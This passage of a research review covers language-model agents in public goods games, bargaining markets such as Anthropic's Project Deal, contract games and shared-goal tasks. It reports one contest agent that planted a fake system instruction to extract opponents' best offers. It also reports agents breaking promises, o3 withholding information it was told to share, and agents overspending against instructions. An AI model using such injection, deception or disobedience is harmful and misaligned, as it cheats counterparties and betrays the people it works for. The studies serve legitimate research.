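Contributions are also an imperfect guide to group success. At medium effort, o3-mini's agents always chose the institution with punishments. Their contributions would have given each of them about 46.6 tokens a round, but they earned 41.5. Punishments account for the difference, since each one destroys four tokens, while a reward only moves a token from one agent to another.

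In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) first tested how prompting a conventional model, GPT-4o, to reason affects its cooperation. In a single round of a four-player public goods game, GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly, but in only 33% when it had to write out 15 steps of reasoning first. Asking it to reflect on its answer and respond again also cut cooperation by more than half, although it may have taken the request as a hint that its first answer was wrong.

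They then compared models from four developers with and without explicit reasoning, running each model 100 times in each of six games. In three games, a model could give up points to benefit others, and in the other three it could accept a loss to punish someone for being unfair. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model cooperated in two of the games, first without explicit reasoning and then with it.

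| Models compared | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95, 16 | 96, 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96, 3 | 100, 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3, 0 | 23, 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet without and with extended thinking | 100, 96 | 99, 93 |

The reasoning models also gave away less when they could divide 100 points between themselves and a partner. Their punishment of other players differed less consistently from that of the non-reasoning models. When one player took points from another, the reasoning model o1 gave up points to punish the taker in 59% of trials, compared with 98% for GPT-4o, but the reasoning versions of DeepSeek and Claude punished more than their non-reasoning counterparts in some games and less in others.

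### What the free-rider gains and the group loses

Li and Shirado also put GPT-4o and o1 together in groups of four for ten rounds, without telling them how long the game would last. At the start, GPT-4o contributed about 95% of the time and o1 about 20%. Each player received 100 points a round and the experimenters doubled the pool, so those rates imply the following average earnings in the first round:

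| Group | Each GPT-4o earns | Each o1 earns |
|---|---|---|
| Four GPT-4o | 195 | |
| Three GPT-4o, one o1 | 157.5 | 232.5 |
| Two of each | 120 | 195 |
| One GPT-4o, three o1 | 82.5 | 157.5 |
| Four o1 | | 120 |

If each of the four agents plays for a different person, choosing a model is itself a social dilemma. Anyone who switches from GPT-4o to o1 gains 37.5 points, whatever the others use, but lowers each of the other three people's scores by 37.5. If all four use o1, they get 120 points each, instead of the 195 they would each get with GPT-4o.

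Playing together led GPT-4o to contribute less and less in later rounds and o1 to contribute somewhat more. In evenly split groups, the overall contribution rate fell from about 58% to below 50%. Within mixed groups, o1 still earned more than GPT-4o, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less. Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average and groups of four o1 agents earned 740. These figures appear to be net gains, because full cooperation would have added 4,000 points to what the group received from the experimenters.

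In this experiment, the reasoning model had more individual success than its partners and a less cooperative disposition, and it lowered group success.

### Intelligence or training?

Neither study shows that general capability caused the selfish choices. Both compare models with and without reasoning training, which is only one way to make a model more capable. Developers can also make it larger or improve its training data. Reasoning training may change a model's habits as well as its abilities. Li and Shirado suggest that reasoning methods may carry a competitive bias, since some come from programs built to beat experts at games such as poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. They have not tested this explanation.

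Their cleanest comparison is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose cooperation hardly changed when they switched reasoning on or off. DeepSeek-V3 is a different kind of exception, since it rarely cooperated in single-round games even without explicit reasoning. Yet it contributed 72% of its tokens in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' repeated game. A low cooperation rate in one game is therefore weak evidence that a model is generally selfish.

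*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* reports cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer predicted its cooperation rate better than its size, reasoning ability or generation did. Among models from the same developer, larger ones often cooperated more. Anthropic's cheaper Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time and its four frontier models about 70%. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time, compared with 6% for the smaller GPT-5 Mini.

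Cooperation rose in some newer generations of models and fell in others. Google's Flash models went from 8% in Gemini 2.0 to 57% in Gemini 3, while OpenAI's Mini models went from 50% in GPT-4o Mini to 6% in GPT-5 Mini. Reasoning made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which cooperated 28.5% of the time without it and 26.5% with it. These mixed results are evidence against the idea that general capability makes models more selfish.

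Two of the strongest models in that study also behaved very differently at the end of a game, which had a known length of ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than half the time up to the ninth, but never in the tenth. That is close to the strategy in the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues, in which a rational player cooperates while its reputation is still worth something. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, when it could only lose points by doing so. It may value cooperation for its own sake, or it may not apply backward induction to such choices.

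*The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* reports another case of a better reasoner free-riding. In that game, a group must invest for some time before getting any return. Agents running on Qwen2.5-7B held back and the project stalled, while agents running on Llama3-8B reached the profitable stage. But two small models from different developers differ in too many ways for us to attribute the result to intelligence.

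### When defection is the right answer

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoopEval* that recent models defect in single-round dilemmas with or without reasoning. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, a small Qwen model, the older GPT-4o, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Every pairing or group of these models played the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, but the player who named it gets $2 extra and the other loses $2, so each wants to undercut the other.

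The recent models almost always defected, and only GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. This counts against the idea that reasoning training alone explains the defection, but less strongly than it seems to, because the researchers had the Qwen model, which is not a reasoning model, write out its reasoning before it answered. Only Gemini without reasoning answered directly. Tewolde and colleagues also suspect that developers now train conventional models on text that reasoning models produced.

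The researchers had told every model to maximise its own points. A model following that instruction should defect in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers' summary of *CoopEval* for general readers describes a concern that "smarter AI models tend to behave more selfishly", but this experiment cannot show whether a model defected out of selfishness or because it was following instructions. GPT-4o sometimes cooperated only because it worked out which action was best and then chose at random, to "stay unpredictable". On average, it earned less than it would have if everyone had defected.

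Other experiments suggest that older or simpler models can cooperate without understanding the game. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) gave non-reasoning models a "harmony game", in which cooperating is a player's best choice whatever the other does, but they cooperated only about 60% of the time. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners kept changing, which makes sense because a stranger is harder to reward or punish later. A Qwen model cooperated in every round under both conditions, and most of the other models were not much less cooperative with changing partners. A model that always cooperates would have a high average cooperation rate but would be easy to exploit.

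Models that defect in a single round may cooperate when told that the other player is similar to them. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested nine models and found that all the modern ones defected essentially every time in the ordinary game. When the models were also given a score for how similar the other player was, many switched to full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80% similarity. This resembles the argument that players who reason alike should cooperate. Under the payoffs used earlier, that argument favours cooperation when the players have more than a 71% chance of making the same choice. With more reasoning effort, the models' choices moved closer to the theory.

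There were exceptions. A GPT model defected at every level of similarity, and a Claude model's cooperation peaked at 70% when the similarity score was 80% but fell to zero at higher scores. Three models cooperated even when the researchers told them only that a score existed and was unavailable. They may have taken the mere mention of similarity as a hint about what they should do.

The wording of a prompt can also reveal that it is a test of game theory. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues began their prompt by telling the agents that they were in a "public goods game", the textbook name. A model trained on textbooks may give the Nash equilibrium because it is the expected answer. When the researchers used a story instead, Llama-3.3-70B still cooperated and o1-mini still defected, so the textbook name cannot be the whole explanation.

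Framing affects how some models play. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment by Lorè and Heydari in which GPT-3.5's choices depended heavily on whether the prompt presented the other player as, say, a diplomatic contact or a casual friend. GPT-4 and Llama 2 paid more attention to the structure of the game. In that experiment, framing influenced the better reasoners less, which is an advantage unless the framing contains useful information about the other player.

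### Changing the rules

Since recent models defect when nothing else is at stake, Tewolde and colleagues tested four ways of giving self-interested agents a reason to cooperate:

- Under repetition, the same players met again with a probability of 80% after each round and saw the last three rounds.
- Under reputation, partners changed every round, but players could see how their new partner had behaved before. In one version, they could also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
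- Under mediation, players could hand their decision to a mediator that followed a published rule.
- Under contracts, players could agree on payments that depended on what each of them did.

The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, where 0% is what they would earn if all defected and 100% is what they would earn if all cooperated. For the last column, the researchers simulated a population in which users gradually switch to whichever models earn more. They could not run this simulation for reputation.

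| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including earlier partners | 23% | |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 32% | |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

In theory, all four arrangements can support full cooperation in equilibrium, but universal defection is also an equilibrium. The differences therefore depend on how easily the models reach the cooperative equilibrium.

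Contracts can make the choice between cooperating and defecting very simple. In Tewolde and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. If a contract makes a lone defector transfer 2 to the other player, each player gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, so neither needs to trust the other or predict its choice.

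A mediator can achieve nearly the same result. Its rule might be to cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and to defect for the one who does if only one delegates. Delegating is never worse than defecting under this rule, and it yields 2 instead of 1 if the other player also delegates. It commits a player to cooperate only if the other does, much as with the programs that read each other's code.

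The models had to design the contracts and mediators themselves. Each player proposed one, all voted, and the winning proposal applied to the whole group. One good proposal was therefore often enough, even if the other players could not have written it. With repetition, by contrast, every player has to start cooperatively and respond sensibly in every round. Mediation did worse than contracts mainly because GPT-4o and the small Qwen model often failed to delegate.

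Reputation worked poorly partly because the models misused the information. They cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record. Seeing more of the partner's history made things worse.

More capable models generally earned more in these games. GPT-4o had the lowest score under repetition, mediation and contracts. With contracts, it achieved 45% of the gain from full cooperation, compared with 114% for Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning. (A player can exceed 100% by receiving payments from others.) Switching reasoning on made little difference to Gemini's overall performance. So a rule that binds everyone can let capable agents do well for themselves and for the group, but somebody has to enforce it. Contracts also require something the players can transfer, such as points or money.

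### Longer memories

Remembering more of an interaction ought to help an agent cooperate, since it cannot reward or punish what it does not know about. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven models in the same four kinds of game. Two or three copies of a model played together for up to 500 rounds. They knew that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another, and they were instructed to aim for the highest long-term reward. The researchers varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80.

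In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the visible history grew. In the other ten, it remained at around 95% or more. The table gives cooperation rates in percent, first with two visible rounds and then with 80.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 51, 7 |
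| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 100, 100 | 99, 98 | 89, 8 | 98, 98 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 100, 100 | 83, 46 | 99, 100 | 45, 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100, 100 | 74, 53 | 70, 35 | 51, 10 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100, 100 | 75, 4 | 93, 13 | 93, 7 |
| Mistral-7B | 97, 85 | 75, 50 | 25, 17 | 38, 35 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92, 21 | 44, 5 | 42, 3 | 29, 3 |

Cooperation declined because a single defection stays on the visible record for up to 80 rounds, and agents that keep reading about it keep retaliating, which adds more defections. In Neyman's theory, extra memory can destroy cooperation because a player uses it to count to the last round, but these agents did not know which round would be last.

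In a trust game experiment, Liu and colleagues replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented records of cooperation. The text was as long as before, but cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested. They also paired agents that could see two rounds with agents that could see 80, and those that could see 80 defected more.

One hypothesis is that stronger models can overcome a history of defection by thinking about the future. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, whose cooperation rates held steady in three games each, often mentioned past defections in their reasoning and cooperated anyway. But the cooperation rate of GPT-OSS-120B, a newer model that OpenAI trained to reason, fell to 13% or less in three games. Capability does not explain in any simple way which models maintain their cooperation rates.

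Written reasoning also had mixed effects on cooperation. With 80 past rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round of the trust game when it answered directly, but only 7% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning. Liu and colleagues highlight such cases by choosing, for each model, the game in which it struggled most. Written reasoning had the opposite effect on Gemma-3-12B in the public goods game. With the same length of history, its agents earned 1.29 a round when they wrote out their reasoning and 1.00 when they didn't. Agents earn 1.00 a round if everyone defects and 1.50 if everyone cooperates.

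Finally, the researchers trained Mistral-7B further on examples of forward-looking reasoning, all from the public goods game. With 80 visible rounds, its cooperation rose from 50% to nearly 100% in that game and from 35% to 100% in the trust game, which was not part of the training. Almost all the examples ended in a decision to cooperate, so the model may partly have learned to cooperate regardless of the reasoning. Its scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and coding hardly changed, so a model can become far more cooperative without becoming noticeably more capable.

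## AI models bargaining with one another

Negotiation leaves more room for skill than a social dilemma, in which each agent chooses from a few fixed moves. Negotiating agents also have to find a deal that suits both sides and agree on a price. When language models bargain with each other, the more capable one usually gets the better price. Its advantage shrinks if the other side has an equally good agent, and it can disappear if the other side walks away or breaks the agreement.

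### Stronger agents get better prices

The most realistic evidence comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which AI agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each employee for a few minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each employee then got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals in ordinary language, without consulting the employees again.

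Anthropic ran four parallel versions of the market with the same people and goods. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only the deals from one of the all-Opus runs were honored. Agents in that run made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

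The two mixed runs are a good test of a capability gap because chance decided who got Haiku. People with an Opus agent completed 2.07 more deals on average than people with a Haiku agent. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These price differences are large, since half of all items sold for $12 or less. In one case, the same person sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $38 with Haiku as the selling agent and $65 with Opus.

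The price estimates are less reliable than the number of deals because they rely on items that sold in more than one run, and the agents chose whom to trade with. If Opus agents also found better opportunities, the estimates overstate what they gained by haggling. An item was about 7 percentage points more likely to sell if Opus offered it, but this result fell just short of statistical significance.

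The owners barely noticed the difference. Of the 28 people whose agent was Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred Opus's deals and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be chance. On a seven-point scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated the two models' deals 4.05 and 4.06 on average. A few dollars may be too little to notice, but people who don't know they are getting worse deals have no reason to look for a better agent.

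Models from other developers show a similar pattern. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models haggle over cars, electronics and houses, each playing buyer and seller against all nine. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The researchers then compared DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models, with GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models in 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed. When selling to R1, the three weaker models received about 7 to 14% less than R1 did as a seller. When buying from R1, they paid 1 to 2% more than R1 did as a buyer.

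In a separate tournament between six versions of Qwen2.5, ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, the larger versions got better prices in both roles. This is better evidence about the effect of capability than a comparison of models from different developers, because models from the same family have much more in common.

Zhu and colleagues also combined each model's prices and profits into one negotiation score, which had a correlation of 0.93 with MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. The correlation appears to include only six of the nine models, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 0.99. The models also ranged widely in ability, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-R1, which tends to raise a correlation, so a sample of closely matched models might show a much weaker one.

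### When both sides upgrade

In Project Deal, Opus sellers received $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers but only $18.63 from Opus buyers. A good agent therefore seems to gain less when it meets another good agent. However, these averages cover different items, so part of the $5.55 gap may reflect what the agents were selling. The same-item estimates are a better guide. If the effects of a better seller and a better buyer simply add up, they imply the following prices:

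| Seller | Buyer | Price compared with a sale between two Haiku agents |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | Haiku | $2.68 higher |
| Haiku | Opus | $2.45 lower |
| Opus | Opus | $0.23 higher |

When both sides switch from Haiku to Opus, the price barely changes, but a side that keeps Haiku while the other uses Opus loses about $2.50 per item. These prices don't affect the group's overall success, since every dollar a seller gains comes from the buyer.

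*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tested all four combinations of a stronger and a weaker model as buyer and seller. The agents negotiated how many units the buyer would order and the total price. Each unit cost $30 to produce and the buyer could resell it for $60, but only the buyer knew whether demand would be high or low. The two sides took turns making offers for up to ten rounds. The table shows the buyer's share of the surplus for GPT-5.2, OpenAI's leading model in the study, and the smaller GPT-5-mini.

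| | GPT-5-mini sells | GPT-5.2 sells |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini buys | 41.9% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5.2 buys | 52.3% | 37.9% |

Each side gets a larger share with GPT-5.2 than with GPT-5-mini, whichever model the other side uses. A buyer who upgrades gains 10.4 percentage points against a seller using GPT-5-mini but only 2.7 against one using GPT-5.2. If both sides upgrade, the buyer's share falls from 41.9% to 37.9%, so the seller gains slightly.

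GPT-5.2 earned more as a seller than GPT-5-mini, $931 compared with $680, by holding out longer. It took 2.46 rounds to reach a deal, while GPT-5-mini took 2.03. GPT-5.2's gain came at the buyer's expense. Pairs of different models achieved 96.8% of the possible surplus and pairs of identical models achieved 96.1%, a difference small enough to be chance.

Larger differences in capability did affect the total. Liang and Xu tested nine models in self-play, three each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Pairs of top models achieved 98.9% of the possible surplus, pairs of mid-range models 96.4%, and pairs of the weakest 91.0%. In this case, pairs did better when both agents were more capable. A deal was always worth making, so the agents could achieve the full surplus, unlike in Myerson and Satterthwaite's model, where private information makes some loss unavoidable.

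The weakest models also made more outright mistakes. In 19.2% of their negotiations, one side accepted a contract that would lose it money, even though the prompt told it to reject such offers. The rate was 0.6% for mid-range models and zero for the top ones. Two models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, accounted for nearly all of these contracts, and they were the only two in the study that weren't reasoning models. They were also the oldest, so we can't tell whether the lack of reasoning caused the mistakes.

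The top models found better contracts than the weakest, but this advantage disappears when delay reduces a deal's value. The top models took 3.25 rounds on average to reach a deal, while the weakest took 2.75 and theoretically perfect bargainers would need only 1.25. After Liang and Xu reduced the value of each deal to account for the delay, the top models achieved 65.3% of the possible surplus and the weakest 65.4%.

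### Equal rank, unequal shares

Liang and Xu also paired the three developers' top models with one another. The table gives each model's average share of the surplus against the other two.

| Model | As buyer | As seller | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 48% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3-Max | 60% | 27% | 44% |

In self-play, all three models had achieved at least 98% of the possible surplus, so they were about equally good at finding valuable contracts. But they differed greatly in how much of that value they kept. Qwen3-Max did better than GPT-5.2 as a buyer and much worse as a seller. When two copies of Qwen3-Max negotiated, the buyer took 91% of the surplus. A single score for bargaining ability would hide this difference between roles, so someone choosing an agent would need to know which side it would represent.

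Liang and Xu conclude that a model's developer can matter more than its capability. But they never paired a weak model from one developer with a top model from another, so their evidence shows only that capability leaves much of the bargaining outcome unexplained among models of similar rank. They also can't tell whether training data, safety training or something else accounts for the differences between developers.

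Patience mattered more than the choice of AI model. The prompts told both agents how quickly each side's profit would lose value with delay. Buyers received 71% of the surplus when they were much more patient than the seller, and 40% when the seller was much more patient. Rubinstein's bargaining model predicts a difference in the same direction but a much larger one, with buyers receiving 91% and 13% if both sides bargained perfectly.

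Liang and Xu's experimental factors explained only about 15% of the variation in models' shares of the surplus, which suggests that much depended on how individual negotiations happened to go. Of the explained variation, patience accounted for 90% and a model's rank within its developer's range for 8%. Raising GPT-5.2's reasoning effort made it reach deals faster but did not significantly change how the surplus was divided.

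But patience was just a number in a prompt, so a person can tell an agent to bargain as if time hardly mattered, regardless of how much delay actually hurts that person. Liang and Xu found that the best number depended on the model and on whether it was buying or selling. Some of an agent's apparent bargaining skill may therefore come from a setting that its user can change without making the agent more capable.

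### Knowing what the other side wants

An agent that understands the other side's priorities can trade something it cares little about for something it values more. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models do this. Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date, interior and warranty. The researchers gave each copy private priorities, drawn at random for every negotiation. In some conditions, one or both copies also received a ranked list of the other's priorities.

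The table shows the average value of the agreed deals to each side. A score of 0 is the point at which an agent would walk away, and 1 is its ideal deal.

| Who had the list | Buyer | Seller | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Giving the list only to the seller raised the buyer's score and lowered the seller's, although the seller's drop was small enough that it might be chance. More negotiations also failed in that condition, but with 100 negotiations in each condition, that could be chance too. If a failed negotiation counts as zero for both sides, the buyer gained nothing and the seller's score fell by about a fifth. There is no sign that the seller benefited from knowing more.

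The informed agents understood the other side's priorities but didn't use this knowledge to get anything in return. By the middle of a negotiation, more than 70% of the priorities they attributed to the other side in their written reasoning were correct. A seller who learns that the buyer badly wants a luxury interior could offer it at a higher price, but sellers tended to move towards what they thought the buyer wanted without improving the terms that mattered most to themselves.

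When buyers and sellers preferred different options for terms such as the car model, interior, warranty or service, buyers got their choice 63% to 91% of the time. Sellers who gave way on the car model or interior did not get a noticeably higher price in return. Cosentino and colleagues also required agents to write down, before each offer, what they would give up and what they wanted in exchange. Among informed agents, this raised the share of failed negotiations from 13% to 20% and did not make the agreed deals more efficient.

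Information did help the pair a little. When both agents had the list, the total value of their deals rose from 1.096 to 1.148, and the deals came closer to the point where neither side could gain without the other losing. Better understanding can therefore help the group without making the agent that has it more successful. Cosentino and colleagues did not compare stronger and weaker models in this experiment, so a more capable model might make better use of what it knows.

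The final price depended mostly on the first price either agent named, and little on how much the buyer and seller cared about price. If other models behave the same way, a bolder opening price may explain part of a stronger agent's advantage. In Project Deal, Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several buyers showed interest. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and accepted $35.

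Agents can also lose by giving away their own information. Zhu and colleagues told buyer agents not to reveal their budget unless necessary, but many did so when the seller asked. Some sellers then demanded a price close to that budget, even when it was above the retail price, and the buyers accepted. Several weaker models made this mistake when they had generous budgets, while GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini and the two DeepSeek models did not.

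Stronger bargainers did not always follow instructions better, though. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 exceeded its spending limit in 2.7% of negotiations, while the small GPT-4o-mini did so in 0.4%. Qwen2.5-7B had the highest rate, at 11.8%. An agent that wins a large discount may still serve its owner badly if it spends money the owner doesn't have.

### Warm and ruthless agents

A hard bargainer can get excellent prices but lose too many deals. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, o3 got the best prices as both buyer and seller but closed relatively few sales. GPT-4.1 was the most profitable seller, earning 13.3 times as much as GPT-3.5. As a hypothetical example, an agent that takes 70% of the surplus but closes only half its deals gets 35% of the total, while one that takes 50% and closes 90% of its deals gets 45%.

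Ruthless tactics had the same problem in an international competition led by MIT researchers. People from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI agents, which then took part in over 180,000 negotiations with each other, including simple sales and contracts with several issues. MIT Sloan (2026), announcing the results in the scientific journal *PNAS*, reports that warm agents consistently did better than cold and ruthless ones.

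One contestant named an agent "The Art of the Deal" and told it to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Other agents often walked away from it, so it had trouble claiming much value even for itself. Another agent, "Therapist 2.0", was told to build rapport above all else, but also to use everything it learned by listening to get as much as possible from the deal. It did well for itself, and its deals were good for its partners too. An agent can talk warmly in this way without caring about the other side.

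The contestants varied the instructions, not the capability of the underlying models, so the competition did not test whether smarter agents bargain better. Its results still matter for interpreting such tests. If researchers compare two models under one prompt, one may do better only because its manner suits that prompt, and different instructions might reverse the result.

Some instructions did affect how well an agent reasoned. The overall winner, "NegoMate", had to think step by step about its goals, the importance of each issue and when it would walk away before each of its nearly 400 negotiations. This resembles the extra thinking that reasoning models do by default. It helped NegoMate, but more reasoning effort did not give GPT-5.2 a larger share of the surplus in Liang and Xu's experiment. GPT-5.2 already reasoned at the lowest setting, so it may have had less to gain.

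Another successful agent, "Inject+Voss", relied on deception. It sent its opponents a message that looked like a system instruction and asked them to list three offers, from their opening offer to their best and final one. The message assured them that Inject+Voss would not see the answers. Many language models follow instructions in the text they read, and the agent used this weakness to learn the best offer each opponent would make. It might do much worse against agents that are harder to fool.

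In Project Deal, by contrast, aggressive instructions made no significant difference. Employees who asked for tough bargaining sold their items for about $6 more, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set. Their agents did not pay less when buying, and they did not clearly sell more or fewer items. "Negotiate hard" is a much milder instruction than one to win at any cost, which may be why it neither helped nor drove other agents away. The market was also friendly, with volunteers trading among colleagues.

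### Promises that nobody enforces

The clearest failure of a stronger model comes from a game in which agents depend on each other's promises. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), two agents had to cross a board of red and blue squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour to enter each square. One agent began with red chips and the other with blue ones, and each needed two of the other's chips to finish. An agent scored 20 points for finishing, plus 5 for each chip it had left, and nothing if it didn't finish.

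Agents could promise to spend a chip on another agent's move later, but they did not have to keep the promise. Once an agent no longer needed help, it gained nothing by spending the chip. The prompts told agents to be selfish and care only about their own scores.

Wyse and colleagues paired GPT-4.1 with Qwen-3-30B, a smaller model they classed as weaker. They also tested the pair with a software-enforced contract. Before moving, the agents negotiated which squares each would cover with its own chips on the other's behalf. A separate model wrote down the terms, and once both agents approved them, software transferred the chips automatically. An agent that could not hand over chips it had promised scored zero. The table shows average scores over 20 boards.

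| | GPT-4.1, no contract | Qwen, no contract | GPT-4.1, enforced contract | Qwen, enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 moves first | 0.0 | 8.0 | 54.0 | 47.2 |
| Qwen moves first | 3.2 | 51.5 | 48.5 | 65.2 |

Without a contract, GPT-4.1 never finished when it moved first, because Qwen refused trades that would have helped both of them and broke all 31 of its promises. When Qwen moved first, GPT-4.1 supplied what Qwen needed for its moves until Qwen could finish, and Qwen then stopped cooperating. Across both move orders, Qwen kept 6 of its 133 promises.

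GPT-4.1 could do well on the same boards without any contract, where two copies of it averaged 60.9 points each. Two copies of Qwen averaged only 5.8, so Qwen's conduct was not a clever strategy. Against Qwen, GPT-4.1 averaged 1.6, which is no better than Qwen did against its own copy and possibly worse. That difference amounts to only a few finished games, so it isn't strong evidence that greater capability hurt. The result does show that a more capable agent can gain almost nothing from its extra ability if it depends on a partner that won't keep its word.

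Wyse and colleagues also paired GPT-4.1 with Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku kept all 81 of its promises, while GPT-4.1 broke 28 of its 109. GPT-4.1 scored about 70 points and Haiku about 62, because GPT-4.1 held on to chips it had promised to spend. The pair still did well, since Haiku kept its promises and GPT-4.1 kept enough of its own for both to finish most games.

Generosity could also raise the joint score. Without contracts, pairs of GPT-4.1 agents achieved 72% of the highest possible joint score across all the boards, including those where one or both players could finish alone, while pairs of Llama 4 Maverick agents achieved 97%. In a version of the game where agents swapped chips immediately, the Llama models were especially likely to make trades that did not benefit them, which a selfish partner could exploit.

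Enforced contracts allowed GPT-4.1 and Qwen to cooperate despite the gap in ability between them. GPT-4.1, the stronger model, averaged about 51 points with Qwen, less than the 63.5 it got with its own copy under the same kind of contract. Qwen averaged about 56, more than the 50 it got with its own copy. Mixed pairs had a similar effect in the early rounds of the experiment in Heidelberg, where lower scorers gained and higher scorers lost.

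Two other kinds of contract helped GPT-4.1 much less. In one, the agents promised each other points for finishing, and the software transferred the points at the end. This gave each agent a reason to help but did not oblige it to help with any move, and GPT-4.1 averaged only about 2 points against Qwen. In the other, the agreement stayed in ordinary language and a separate model decided whether it covered each move. GPT-4.1 averaged about 24 points with this contract.

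Across all six models in the study, ordinary-language contracts and contracts that software could execute both covered an average of 1.3 of the two squares for which each player needed help, so the agents usually had to make further arrangements. They proposed only 1.4 of these per game with an ordinary-language contract, compared with 3.0 with an executable one. When they declined to trade, they usually gave the existing contract as their reason, even though it often covered too few squares for them to finish.

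## AI models working towards a shared goal

An agent that defects or holds out for a better price may be serving its own interests. But if capable models do badly together when they all have the same goal and lose nothing by helping, rational selfishness can't explain it, so the cause must be their skills or habits.

### Sharing information for free

Yadav, Black and Sourbut created these conditions in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, the study that found almost no correlation between models' Chatbot Arena ratings and their performance in groups. Ten copies of a model play employees of one company for 20 rounds. Each agent starts with its own share of 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget or a region's market data. An agent always has two tasks. Each task requires four particular pieces, and the agent earns $10,000 when it submits them together.

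A directory shows who has which piece. Agents can send unlimited requests and replies, and they keep a copy of any piece they send. The prompt tells all of them to maximise the company's total revenue and to cooperate.

The best policy is to ask for every missing piece, send whatever others ask for, and submit each task as soon as it is complete. An agent that asks in one round can submit in the next, so it can finish two tasks every two rounds. Ten agents would complete 200 tasks in 20 rounds. A simple program that followed this policy averaged 204, slightly more because the pieces spread among the agents as the game goes on.

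Most of the language models fell far short of that. To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. With automated requests, software asks for every missing piece, and the agents decide only whether to reply and when to submit. A group that does badly here seems unwilling to help. With automated replies, software answers every request truthfully, and the agents decide what to ask for and when to submit. A group that does badly here lacks the skill to use the help. The table gives completed tasks as a percentage of 204.

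| Model | Normal play | Automated requests | Automated replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 70 | 75 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

OpenAI's o3 did worse than the weaker o3-mini in normal play. It completed 95% of the possible tasks when software guaranteed the replies, but only 15% when the agents had to reply to each other. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3 could do the job but withheld information. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents, by contrast, replied readily but were poor at asking for what they needed.

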